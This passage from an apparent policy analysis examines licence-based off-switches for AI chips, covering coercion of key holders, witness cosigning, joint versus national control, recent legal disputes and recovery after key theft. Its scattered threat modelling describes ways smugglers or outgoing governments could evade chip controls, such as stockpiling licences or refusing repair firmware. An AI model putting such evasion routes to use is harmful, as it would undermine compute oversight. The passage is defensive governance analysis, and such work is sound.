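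The government still wanted to neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected that position and confirmed the notice publicly (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The tribunal inferred that the government had authorised briefings to the press, according to a summary from the chambers of some of the barristers (Crane, 2026). Britain had also let Apple brief senior American officials. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that this permission covered the Vice President and the Attorney General but excluded Congress.

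The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. The full hearing should take place in the first half of 2027, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026).

The public learned of this order through leaks. Apple's customers could see that a feature had disappeared, but they had no technical record of the reason. A chip owner whose licence failed to arrive would have even less information about the cause.

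Martin writes that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing the feature. A company distributing chip licences could not protect its customers by leaving a country, because their chips would soon stop working.

The courts were also slow compared with the life of a chip licence. At least two years will have passed between the notice and the hearing on whether it was lawful. With the sample licence in Petrie's 2024 design and one spare, a chip would stop in less than two weeks without renewal. A law could make the regulator keep renewing licences until a court has ruled, but a smuggler could then go to court just to gain time. A preliminary hearing within the life of one licence might be a reasonable compromise.

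### Removing the ability to obey

American prosecutors' argument in 2016 depended on Apple's technical ability to comply. A company that expects such orders can try to give up that ability in advance, as Apple did for customers who used Advanced Data Protection.

Chip designers could do this in the device that stores a private key or in the chip itself. The device could reject conflicting requests, as Aarne and Petrie suggest for approvers' keys, though this fails if another copy of the key exists. The chip could reject certain rules no matter who signed them. A hard-wired public key works this way, because no order to the maker can change which licence key an existing chip accepts.

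The British case shows how a government might respond. A spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies. A state could likewise order a chip maker to keep more control over its next generation of chips. Chips already sold would keep their protection, but chips that are more resistant to changes are also harder to repair.

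Ensuring that a key holder can't be forced to block a chip's work requires a permission that nobody can withdraw, like the baseline ruleset in some versions of flexHEG. Dalrymple describes sharing an AI model on similar terms, so that the recipient can run it on its own hardware and the provider can't later revoke access. A permanent permission for ordinary work would prevent a threatened administrator from stopping that work by failing to sign, but it would also prevent a regulator from doing so for a good reason.

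### Delay periods

Chips could also refuse to load new rules until the update containing them had been public for a set period, such as 14 days. This would give a company ordered to sign an update time to challenge the order, or a threatened employee time to find help, before chips loaded the update. The chip would need a trustworthy record of when the update became public, such as a signed timestamp.

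Two weeks would probably be too short for a full court case. If Apple had signed on the day of the order, a 14-day delay would have ended on 1 March 2016, three weeks before the hearing. A longer delay would leave security flaws open for longer, because repairs would have to wait too. A delay also doesn't help if the key holder is forced to refuse licences, because chips need their next licence on time. In that case, the only useful delay is the time a chip can run on its stored licences.

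### Public logs and witnesses

A public log is a list of everything a key holder has signed. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so anyone with a copy can tell if the operator changes an old entry. If chips accepted only updates in the log, a government could still force a maker to sign an update, but everyone could see it.

A dishonest log operator could show one version of the log to the public and another to a particular chip. The chip could compare its version with those on other computers, but someone who controls its internet connection could block the comparison. An attacker could also make up a log for a chip with no outside connection.

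Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, propose a solution that works even if the device is offline. Applied to chip firmware, it would work like this:

1. The maker publishes a list of independent witnesses, such as universities, companies and public bodies, and their public keys go into the chip.
2. When the maker wants to sign an update, it first sends the update to the witnesses.
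3. Each witness makes some basic checks, records the update publicly and adds its signature.
4. The chip loads the update only if the maker and enough witnesses have signed.

The witnesses mainly make sure that the update can't stay secret, and they don't need to know whether it is good to do this. Someone who has stolen the maker's key, or forced the maker to use it, must either control enough witnesses or show the update to an honest one.

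Witnesses can also stop a maker from giving different chips different firmware under the same version number. Suppose there are ten witnesses, at most three are dishonest, and a chip requires seven signatures. Two conflicting versions would need 14 signatures, so at least four witnesses would have to sign both. At least one of those four would be honest and would refuse. In general, this works with 3*f* + 1 witnesses and 2*f* + 1 required signatures, where *f* is the largest number that might be dishonest.

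The software can handle far more than ten witnesses. In tests by Syta and colleagues, more than 8,000 witnesses signed jointly in about two seconds. The joint signature was typically under 100 bytes when few witnesses were missing, and it took about as long to check as one ordinary signature. The method suits firmware, which makers release occasionally, better than licences, which need signing continuously. A regulator could have witnesses sign licences in batches, but each chip would then need extra code or circuits to check that its licence belonged to the batch.

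Witnessing would have made a secret version of the San Bernardino order much harder to carry out. The phone would have run Apple's special file only after the file appeared in the witnesses' records. If a law like Britain's also forbade disclosure, the company would have to break the secrecy rule or fail to deliver the update. The state might then pressure the witnesses, so they should not all be in one country.

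An AI chip's check for witness signatures would have to be in the permanent code that starts the chip. If it were only in updatable firmware, the maker could sign a version without it. An H100's start-up code can't be rewritten and accepts NVIDIA's signature alone, so NVIDIA could not fully add this protection to chips already sold.

If a chip requires six of ten witnesses to sign each update, any five can block one by refusing, so a complete list of who has power over the chip has to include them. Syta and colleagues suggest that a phone could require many witnesses for automatic updates but few or none when its owner unlocks it and installs the update by hand. This would make it pointless for witnesses to extort the manufacturer. This approach suits phones, where the aim is to protect the owner, but it would be a mistake on chips meant to control their owners, because a smuggler with an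 accomplice at the manufacturer could manually install firmware that no witness had seen.

### Why a log misses a forced refusal

A log records signatures, so a refusal to sign leaves no entry. Syta and colleagues state that they do not try to protect their system against an authority that stops signing, because they assume the authority wants its statements signed. A regulator under pressure to suspend someone's chips would want to withhold its signature.

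Owners could log their licence requests publicly, and the regulator could be given 48 hours to answer each one with either a licence or a signed refusal giving reasons. Anyone could then see which requests had gone unanswered. They still couldn't tell whether the cause was a threat, a secret order or a fault, and a regulator under pressure could sign a refusal with a false reason. The log would also reveal how many chips each owner was running, unless it concealed the owners' names.

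A log therefore helps an owner prove that something is wrong, but restarting the chip requires another signer or a court that can make the first one sign.

### Five holders under one minister

Splitting a key among several holders protects against pressure only if they can refuse independently. Suppose each of five holders has a 10% chance of giving way to an improper demand in a year, and three signatures are required. If the holders are independent, the chance that at least three give way is about 0.9%, by the same calculation as for absent holders. If all five work for one minister, and there is a 10% chance that the minister gives an improper order that they obey, the chance rises to 10%. The five then protect against pressure no better than a single holder would, as was the case with Clipper's two escrow agencies.

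Some key holders can share a superior without letting that superior issue or block licences alone. If licences expire and any *k* of *n* holders can issue a new one, an authority that controls *m* holders can't issue a licence alone when *m* is less than *k*. It can't block one alone when *m* is at most *n* − *k*, because enough other holders remain to issue it. When three of five holders must approve, one authority can therefore control two of them without gaining either power. When two or four must approve, it can control only one, and when one or all five must approve, it can't control any.

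Putting the key holders in different countries reduces the number that any one government can command. But an American company's subsidiary in Ireland may obey its head office, and allied governments may act together. Syta and colleagues suggest dividing witnesses into geopolitical regions and requiring approval from enough regions. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, would be one region, so approval from witnesses in all five countries would count only once.

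Governments can also pressure each other. In July 2025 an official in Britain's technology department told the *Financial Times* that the American vice-president was very annoyed about the demand to Apple and that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". Britain seems to have given way in part and then tried again. If one approver of a jointly governed chip depended on another for defence or trade, it might sign under pressure while appearing to act freely.

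### How the three arrangements hold up

If a chip has no off-switch, nobody can suspend it by refusing to sign, and its owner can decline any harmful firmware that a government has made the maker sign. Police could still seize or unplug chips in their own country, though that is hard to do secretly. This arrangement is safest for owners under every kind of pressure in the table, but it leaves smuggled chips running.

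National control is the weakest option against misuse by the government that runs it. The regulator's staff answer to the same executive as the official giving the improper order, and American law already limits court challenges to export decisions. The chip maker, the only other body with a key, can resist signing bad firmware, as Apple resisted the FBI, but it can't supply a licence that the regulator withholds. National control does better against foreign pressure. Another state might force the maker's local staff to hold back licences, but it couldn't make them sign one without the regulator's key. However, a state that gained access to the firmware key could bypass the regulator, and so could anyone who threatened the right employees.

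Joint control gives the best protection against forced changes to the rules, because someone would have to pressure every approver. It gives less protection against forced refusals. If an extension needs signatures from two of three approvers, pressuring two of them to refuse could lock every chip.

Joint control with independent witnesses looks best for a government that worries most about secret changes to chips. An owner who mainly fears losing access should prefer chips with no off-switch, or at least permanent permission for ordinary work. National control could become much safer for owners if the law limited the grounds for refusing a licence and a court could order a renewal before the chip stopped.

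Such limits would need testing in real cases. The 2027 hearing may show whether British law lets ministers require a foreign company to keep a technical ability that it wants to give up. In the United States, an appeals court could decide whether a judge can make a company write and sign software, or Congress could settle it by statute. None of these would show whether courts can deal with a wrongful suspension in time. The best evidence that they can would be a case in which an owner challenged a refusal, won, and received a new licence before the old one expired.

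Drills could replace the guess of 10%. With permission from senior management, organisers could send signing staff a convincing but improper order and record how many obeyed, how many reported it and how quickly. They could also add a harmless update for a single chip to the log to see whether any witness asked about it, and withhold one volunteer's licence to see how soon someone outside found the cause. A drill can't reproduce a real threat to somebody's family, so its results would probably overstate how well staff would resist one.

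## If the key holder and the legal authority are opponents

A key holder and a government can also openly oppose each other without any mistake or secret order. Sometimes the company that can withhold a technology rejects its government's policy. In other cases it obeys, which harms a user whom that government opposes. No AI chip on the market has a known off-switch, so the closest cases involve an AI model, an email account, a chip under suspicion and the machines that make chips.

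### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the new title of the Secretary of Defense), ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

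On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March. The department gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

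The case depended partly on what Anthropic could technically do. On 17 March Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with the company, told the California court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon has it. The delivered model doesn't change. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. Anthropic also can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude, so its two prohibitions were only contract terms. In a second declaration a week later, Michael no longer mentioned a shut-off and wrote only about the risk from updates.

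The government had therefore stopped arguing that Anthropic could suspend Claude and argued instead that Anthropic could misuse its power to update Claude. An owner of H100s is in a similar position with NVIDIA. The existing firmware keeps working, but only NVIDIA can sign the next version.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The law behind this designation covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and Lin read it as applying to covert acts, not to a supplier that openly insists on its terms. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

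Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld that exclusion on 25 September. The vote was 2–1. This law is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's holding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority was not persuaded by Anthropic's argument that it has no kill switch, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

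Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and becoming a national security threat.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, defends the broad reading. It argues that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if the supplier has no wish to sabotage anything. That seems right, since an army that loses a tool in mid-operation suffers the same harm whatever the supplier's reasons. But it doesn't follow that the government needs a special label to deal with the risk. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that a dissatisfied government can just not buy the model, according to Bloomberg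 Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases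 since 2018. For now, only one of the two designations is in force, since the other is void.

Both rulings concern a model, not a chip. But the majority's reasoning would apply more strongly to a company that delivers chip licences, because such a company really could stop chips within days. The US government might then find that a licensing system it had required was a supply-chain risk to its own chips. It could exempt military chips, or sign and deliver their licences itself.

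### A service the supplier still runs

Microsoft had the kind of power over a military customer that Anthropic lacked. It began a review after *The Guardian* published allegations about a unit of the Israeli military on 6 August 2025. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit in Israel's defence ministry. He wrote that Microsoft is a company, not a government, and decides what to offer its customers.

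Microsoft could do this because it was still running the services, while the Pentagon had its own copy of Claude. A chip that needs licences is more like Microsoft's service, even though it sits in its owner's building, because it runs only as long as the key holder keeps cooperating.

### The prosecutor's email

Microsoft was also involved in the best-known dispute about a user whom the supplier's government opposed. In February 2025, President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May, the Associated Press report *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) cited court staff who said Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address. Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

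Microsoft denies that it stopped or suspended services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* reports that the company says it stayed in contact with the court during the "disconnecting" of Khan's account. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* relays another version of the denial, in which the court itself moved Khan's email to Proton. Microsoft later apologised to a British parliamentary committee for inaccurate evidence on the subject and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Microsoft maintains that the court decided who had access.

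These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the staff were talking about Khan's account and Microsoft's denial is about its services to the court as a whole. Both sides accept that Khan lost the account but disagree about who disconnected it.

If it was the court, it may have acted to protect everyone else's email. The same thing could happen with chips. Suppose a data centre rents computing to 50 customers and one of them comes under sanctions. The data centre might cut that customer off itself to avoid risking the licences for all its chips. The key holder would not have refused any requests, so a public log of unanswered licence requests would show nothing unusual.

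### China and the H20

Suspicion of an off-switch can cause a dispute even if no off-switch exists. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over concerns that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, Fortune (2025) reported. The regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents. NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

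The summons did not ban purchases of the H20. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty. The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration lifted its block on H20 sales to China, and Beijing had other reasons to favour Chinese chips, so any later change in Chinese orders would be hard to attribute to the suspicion alone.

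NVIDIA couldn't settle this kind of question with a denial. It would have had to show its design to Chinese inspectors and let them compare it with finished chips. NVIDIA itself lists independent validation as part of good security. Even if the inspectors found no problems, their findings would cover only the firmware that existed at the time.

Buyers who suspected a hidden switch could keep their chips offline and refuse new firmware. Switching to Chinese chips was harder, since few Chinese developers had trained a notable model on them.

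### Chipmaking machines in Taiwan

A remote switch may also protect the lawful owner from an enemy who seizes the equipment. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the world's most advanced chipmaking machines, and TSMC uses them in Taiwan. Both companies can disable the machines if China invades, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024). American officials had privately raised the danger with Dutch and Taiwanese officials, and ASML assured the Dutch government that it could disable the machines remotely. The Netherlands had also run simulations, according to Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*.

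The claim is plausible, but it comes from unnamed sources who may have wanted China to hear it. A threat to disable the machines could discourage an invasion only if China knew about it.

If the report is right, an army could capture the factory and still not control the machines in it. But a remote command to disable them needs a working connection, which an invader would probably try to cut in the first hours. Somebody would have to give the order before then, perhaps while it was still unclear whether an invasion had begun. Expiring licences would need no connection, though the invader would still have working machines until the last licence ran out.

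It is also unclear who could lawfully give the order. ASML is subject to Dutch law, TSMC is a Taiwanese company, and American officials had raised the concern. The three governments might disagree about whether to disable the machines or wait.

### What each side can do alone

The table applies these cases to chips that need licences, on the assumption that a company holds the licence key and a government has the legal authority.

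| Move | What the key holder can do | What the government can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Refuse to sign licences or updates | Refuse contracts or export permits | Chips run until their stored licences end |
| Delay | Sign or deliver late | Hold up approvals | A long delay becomes a refusal |
| Resign | Staff leave | Officials leave | The key may stay behind and keep working |
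| Litigate | Ask a court to cancel an order | Ask a court to enforce one | Courts take weeks or months |
| Seize | Move or destroy the key before the police arrive | Take over the signing site | Police have power only in their own country |
| Replace | Find other customers | Find or build another supplier | Replacing chips takes years |

Delay is the hardest of these to prove. If a chip uses seven-day licences and each new one arrives a day late, the chip is idle one day in eight. A spare licence would cover the gaps and hide the delays for about two months. The key holder could blame an overloaded server, and the government would need access to the company's records to show otherwise.

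Resignation matters most when people have to act in person. If three of five key holders resign and take their credentials with them, the other two can't sign under a 3-of-5 rule. But a server that licenses a million chips automatically would keep running without the staff who resigned, at least until something broke. A court can order a company to sign, but it would find it much harder to make a particular engineer come back to work.

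Anthropic's lawsuits moved too slowly to have kept a licensed chip running. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March 2026. The California court suspended the designation challenged there a little over two weeks later. The D.C. Circuit took 28 days to refuse an emergency request and 200 days to decide the case. A chip with one spare weekly licence would have stopped before any of these rulings. The D.C. Circuit also held that, because the matter was urgent, the department could exclude Anthropic first and hear its response afterwards. If courts treated chip licences the same way, an owner might get a hearing only after its chips had stopped.

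Seizing the company's premises might not give a government the ability to sign. A tamper-resistant signing device may need the credentials of several officers, and the company may keep a copy of the key abroad. The company could also destroy the key, which would eventually stop every chip that depended on it, including the government's own. Compelling the company by law carries less risk of this, which may be one attraction of statutes like the Defense Production Act.

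Replacing a model supplier is much easier than replacing a chip supplier. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude, while Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips would take years to displace older ones.

A user in a hostile state is safest with chips that have no off-switch, because it would lose only future purchases and updates. It is most exposed if one government controls the switch, because it would then depend on that government's foreign policy. The risk would be between these two if any one of several states could issue licences, although disputes among approvers could still delay changes to the rules.

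### When the government changes

An election can replace the legal decision-maker in a day, but it doesn't change the keys in existing chips. Its practical effect would therefore depend on who held the private key.

If a government agency holds the key, the new government inherits it. That is how democratic control should work, but it is also the danger that Zimmermann described in the 1990s, because the agency could use the key against the government's opponents without an engineer having to change anything.

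If a company holds the key, the new government gets the legal authority but not the ability to sign. A company that preferred the old policy could delay, go to court or demand concessions, as in the table.

If voters elected a government that promised to end licensing, repealing the law would not remove the licence check from existing chips. Under Petrie's 2024 design, the chip maker would have to sign firmware without the check, and owners would have to install it. Under the 2025 design, nobody could remove the check, because it is part of the circuit. The government would have to pay for a signing service until the last of those chips wore out, or they would all stop working. A licensing law should therefore specify who signs licences after it is repealed.

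An outgoing government could also try to limit its successor's control over the chips. In the 2024 design, licences are undated files, and 54 copies of the sample licence would keep a chip running for a year. A government that had lost an election could sign 54 licences for each chip its allies owned and hand them over before leaving office. The new government couldn't cancel them by changing the law. It would need the owners to install new firmware with a different public key, and they would have good reason not to. The random numbers in the 2025 design prevent stockpiling, but a single licence with a very large allowance would have much the same effect until the chip restarted.

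Staggered terms could soften these changes. Suppose five people hold the licence key, any three can sign, and each serves for ten years, with one seat opening every two years. A government that lasts four years would appoint two holders, too few to issue or block a licence. A government that won a second term would appoint a third and could then do both. The arrangement also fails if ministers can dismiss the holders. The law would have to protect their jobs, but a new majority could repeal that protection too.

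### Whether mutual dependence prevents abuse

People who favour a national or shared off-switch can reply that governments would rarely abuse it because they would suffer too. American companies design the leading AI chips, and TSMC, which relies on Dutch machines, makes them in Taiwan. A government that switched off another country's chips would risk losing supplies, sales and allies. It could probably do this only once, because other customers would then look for chips without a switch.

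However, most countries have little to retaliate with. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else. A country that rents all its AI computing from abroad can't threaten to switch anything off in return. It may have other means of pressure, such as minerals or military bases, but many have none that would worry Washington or Beijing.

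The Anthropic dispute suggests that the government's dependence on a company's technology limits the damage from a conflict but doesn't prevent it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting where he issued his ultimatum. The department then required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, but banned its own contractors from using the company. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the company was discussing its newer model, Mythos, with White House officials.

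A rough calculation shows when dependence should deter a government from cutting off a rival's chips. Suppose the government would gain *G* from the cut-off and lose *C* if the rival retaliated, and the probability of retaliation is *p*. The cut-off is worthwhile if *G* is greater than *p* × *C*. If *G* is 10 and *C* is 15, the government holds back only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is at least two-thirds.

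The chance of retaliation is probably high after a public shutdown of a whole country's chips. It is lower if the target is one person or company and people can argue about who was responsible, as they still do over Khan's email. In a war, *G* may be so large that no plausible retaliation would matter. As a rival builds its own chips, it becomes less dependent and the switch loses its value. A government that expects this to happen soon has a reason to use the switch while it still works.

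Researchers could test the argument by collecting historical cases in which one country was able to cut off technology that another relied on, and checking whether it held back more often when the other could retaliate. They would have to include cases in which no cutoff happened, because successful deterrence prevents one.

If the full D.C. Circuit rehears Anthropic's case, its ruling may show whether an American supplier can openly refuse its own government without the government treating it as a security risk. If a chip maker eventually sold the same chip with and without a licence requirement, the price difference would measure how much customers feared losing the licence, although some of it would reflect ordinary worries about outages.

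## Who can restore control after a compromise

After a theft or a takeover, the body with the legal right to repair a licensing system may be unable to do so. A repair needs a signature that the chips still accept and that the intruder can't override. It must also be installed on the chips, and an owner who benefits from the compromise has a strong incentive to refuse it.

The table covers five kinds of compromise. Except where it mentions hard-wired keys, it assumes Petrie's 2024 design, which keeps the regulator's public key in updatable firmware.

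| Event | Who can repair it? | With which key? | Can the repair reach chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen licence key | The chip maker, with firmware that contains a new public key for the regulator; nobody, if the key is hard-wired | The firmware key | Yes, if the owner installs it |
| Stolen firmware key | The maker, if the chip also trusts a higher-ranking key; otherwise nobody | The higher-ranking key | Only if the factory built that key in |
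| Flaw in the chip | The maker, if the flaw is in updatable firmware; nobody, if it is in the circuits or permanent start-up code | The firmware key | Only for firmware flaws, and only if the owner installs it |
| Captured key-holding body | Whoever can take that body's key off the chip's list | The firmware key, or the keys of enough other holders | Yes, if the owner installs it |
| Weakened signature algorithm | The maker, if firmware does the checking and the firmware's own signatures are still sound | The firmware key | Not if the weak algorithm is in circuits or permanent start-up code |

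Someone running a smuggled chip on forged licences won't install firmware that rejects those licences. Stating a minimum firmware version in each licence doesn't help, because the forger writes the licences. Firmware that expires works better, because the holder of the firmware key sets the deadline, and the forger doesn't have that key. The chip should measure the deadline with a clock. Petrie and Aarne warn that if the chip counts its own working cycles instead, an owner could save up time by secretly leaving it idle. A smuggler could stockpile unrepaired chips that way.

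A signed update cannot repair a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite. In April 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw in the permanent start-up code of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch games console. NVIDIA could correct chips that were still at the factory, but not those in the more than 14 million consoles that Nintendo had already sold. The flaw let owners run software that Nintendo had not signed, and a smuggler would want to do roughly the same with an AI chip. A regulator facing such a flaw in AI chips could only try to find the affected chips or wait for them to become obsolete.

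### Fixed and replaceable keys

In 2023 criminals published files from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker. The files included private keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks the first firmware a PC runs. The keys were for more than 100 MSI products. Keys from LCFC, which makes laptops for Lenovo, leaked the same year. Boot Guard relies on a fingerprint of the maker's key in the PC's hardware. According to the firmware security company Binarly (2025), this fingerprint can't easily be updated once it is set, and some devices were still affected two years later.

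MSI could use new keys for new models. For the old ones, it could do little more than tell customers to download firmware only from its own website. That is reasonable advice for PC owners, who don't want a criminal's firmware, but the owner of a licensed AI chip might deliberately seek out unofficial firmware.

If MSI's customers had been able to replace the fixed key, somebody would have had to hold the key that authorised the replacement. In Secure Boot, a related system, that is the platform key, which Binarly calls the "de-facto 'master key'". In 2024 Binarly found PCs on sale whose platform key contained the words "DO NOT TRUST". The firmware supplier AMI had made the key for testing, and the PC makers had never replaced it. Another leak in 2023 had exposed its private half, which put millions of devices at risk.

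Making a key replaceable therefore moves the danger to a more powerful key.

| Arrangement | Who can repair a stolen licence key? | Who could take over the chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired licence key | Nobody, for chips already made | Only someone who gets that key |
| Maker can replace it | The maker | The maker, or a thief with its firmware key |
| Any *k* of *n* holders can replace it | Any *k* holders | Any *k* holders acting together |

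Suppose a thief has a 1% chance each year of copying any one key, and that a chip is useful for five years. With a hard-wired licence key, the chance of permanently losing control of those chips is about 4.9%. If the maker can replace the licence key, it can recover from this theft. But the maker's firmware key has the same 4.9% risk of being copied, and a thief who had it could do more damage. A replaceable licence key helps only if the key that authorises its replacement is much safer. If replacing the licence key required keys from three of five independent holders, each with a 1% yearly risk of theft, the chance of a thief copying at least three within five years would be about 1 in 900. If the holders also changed all five keys every year, it would fall to about 1 in 20,000.

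This is a strong argument for replaceable keys only when the threat is theft. An owner who distrusts the key holders may still prefer a key that nobody can change.

### Replacing the keys in Windows PCs

Secure Boot checks the software that a Windows PC loads before Windows itself. The original Microsoft certificates for it, which are signed files containing public keys, date from 2011 and expired in 2026. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) describes a hierarchy:

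- The platform key, which usually belongs to the PC maker, is at the top.
- Below it are enrolment keys, which can belong to Microsoft or the maker.
- Anyone with an enrolment key can change two lists, one of software the PC may start and one of software it must refuse.

Microsoft's enrolment certificate expired on 24 June, its certificate for other companies' start-up software on 27 June, and its certificate for the Windows boot loader on 19 October. Microsoft had prepared replacements in 2023.

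Every Windows PC had the same Microsoft certificates, so Microsoft could sign one addition to the list of permitted software for all of them. But it could not replace its own enrolment key without the PC makers. *UEFI Secure Boot Certificates*, from the Linux firmware update project fwupd, explains that the PC maker has to sign that change with its platform key. Each maker therefore had to supply its own version of the change.

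Some PC makers couldn't or wouldn't provide a signed update. Microsoft (2026) warned owners of blocked PCs that the maker might no longer support their model or be able to provide the firmware. At least one maker had lost the private half of its platform key. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* describes the customer as "ultimately responsible" for updating the certificates, but customers can't sign the update themselves and, in these cases, can't get a signed one from anyone else.

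The certificate replacement seems to have gone well for most people. *Microsoft released the Windows 11 Secure Boot update for all PCs* (Windows Latest, 2026) reported that the June update extended automatic replacement to the vast majority of supported consumer PCs for which Microsoft had diagnostic data. All the old certificates had expired by late October. *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (Maldonado, 2026) reported that PCs without the new ones still started but no longer received repairs to their start-up software.

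The PCs left behind kept working because Secure Boot doesn't stop a computer when a certificate expires. But a chip that missed a change of licence key would stop once its stored licences ran out. fwupd had delivered more than 10 million updates to the list of forbidden software, and over 99% had succeeded. Yet if even 1% of licensed chips failed to take a new key, 10,000 in every million would stop. Some PCs also lacked enough free memory for the new certificates, and a design that has to fit a regulator's records into a chip's few spare bits could run into the same problem.

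The servers that deliver repairs have their own keys. PCs use a separate set of certificates to recognise genuine Windows Update servers, and those expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* warns that some versions of Windows will need action from IT staff. A PC that misses this change could lose access to Windows Update and the later repairs it delivers. A chip regulator would similarly need to keep its delivery servers' keys up to date, or have another way to send owners a repair.

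### Separate keys for separate jobs

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification for keeping software updates safe even after someone steals a key. It grew out of *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson, Cappos and colleagues, 2010). TUF assigns different roles to different keys, so that the keys a server uses every day have the least authority.

| Role | What it signs | What a thief could do with this role's keys alone |
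|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for every role, and how many signatures each role needs | Replace all the other keys |
| Targets | Fingerprints of the genuine update files | Nothing, until the snapshot and timestamp roles also sign |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the signed lists | Nothing, until the timestamp role also signs |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is newest | Hide new updates for a while |

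The timestamp key has to be on a connected server because it signs so often. The root keys can stay offline, in safes in different places, since their holders need them only to change the list or renew it before it expires. Each role can also require several signatures.

A chip could use the same arrangement for licences. Suppose its root list, version 1, names five root keys, A to E, and requires three of them to sign any new list. It also names the regulator's licence key, L1. If someone steals L1, the repair works like this:

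1. The regulator creates a new licence key, L2, on a clean machine.
2. The root holders write version 2 of the list, with L2 in place of L1. A, B and C sign it.
3. The owner loads version 2 onto the chip.
4. The chip confirms that the version number has gone up by exactly one. It then looks for at least three valid signatures from the root keys in version 1, and at least three from the root keys in version 2.
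5. The chip stores version 2. From then on it rejects anything signed with L1.

The two signature checks in step 4 matter when a root key changes. If a thief copies key B, the holders can write version 3, which lists A, C, D, E and a new key, F. Signatures from A, C and D pass both checks, because those keys are on both lists. The check against the old list prevents an outsider from appointing new holders, and the check against the new list shows that enough of the new holders have working keys. A chip that has been offline since version 1 has to load version 2 before version 3.

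This arrangement can withstand the theft of two root keys or the destruction of two. A thief with three could write the next version of the list and remove the rightful holders from it. If the holders still had copies of their keys, they could write a competing version, and each chip would accept whichever arrived first. If three keys were destroyed, nobody could change the list again.

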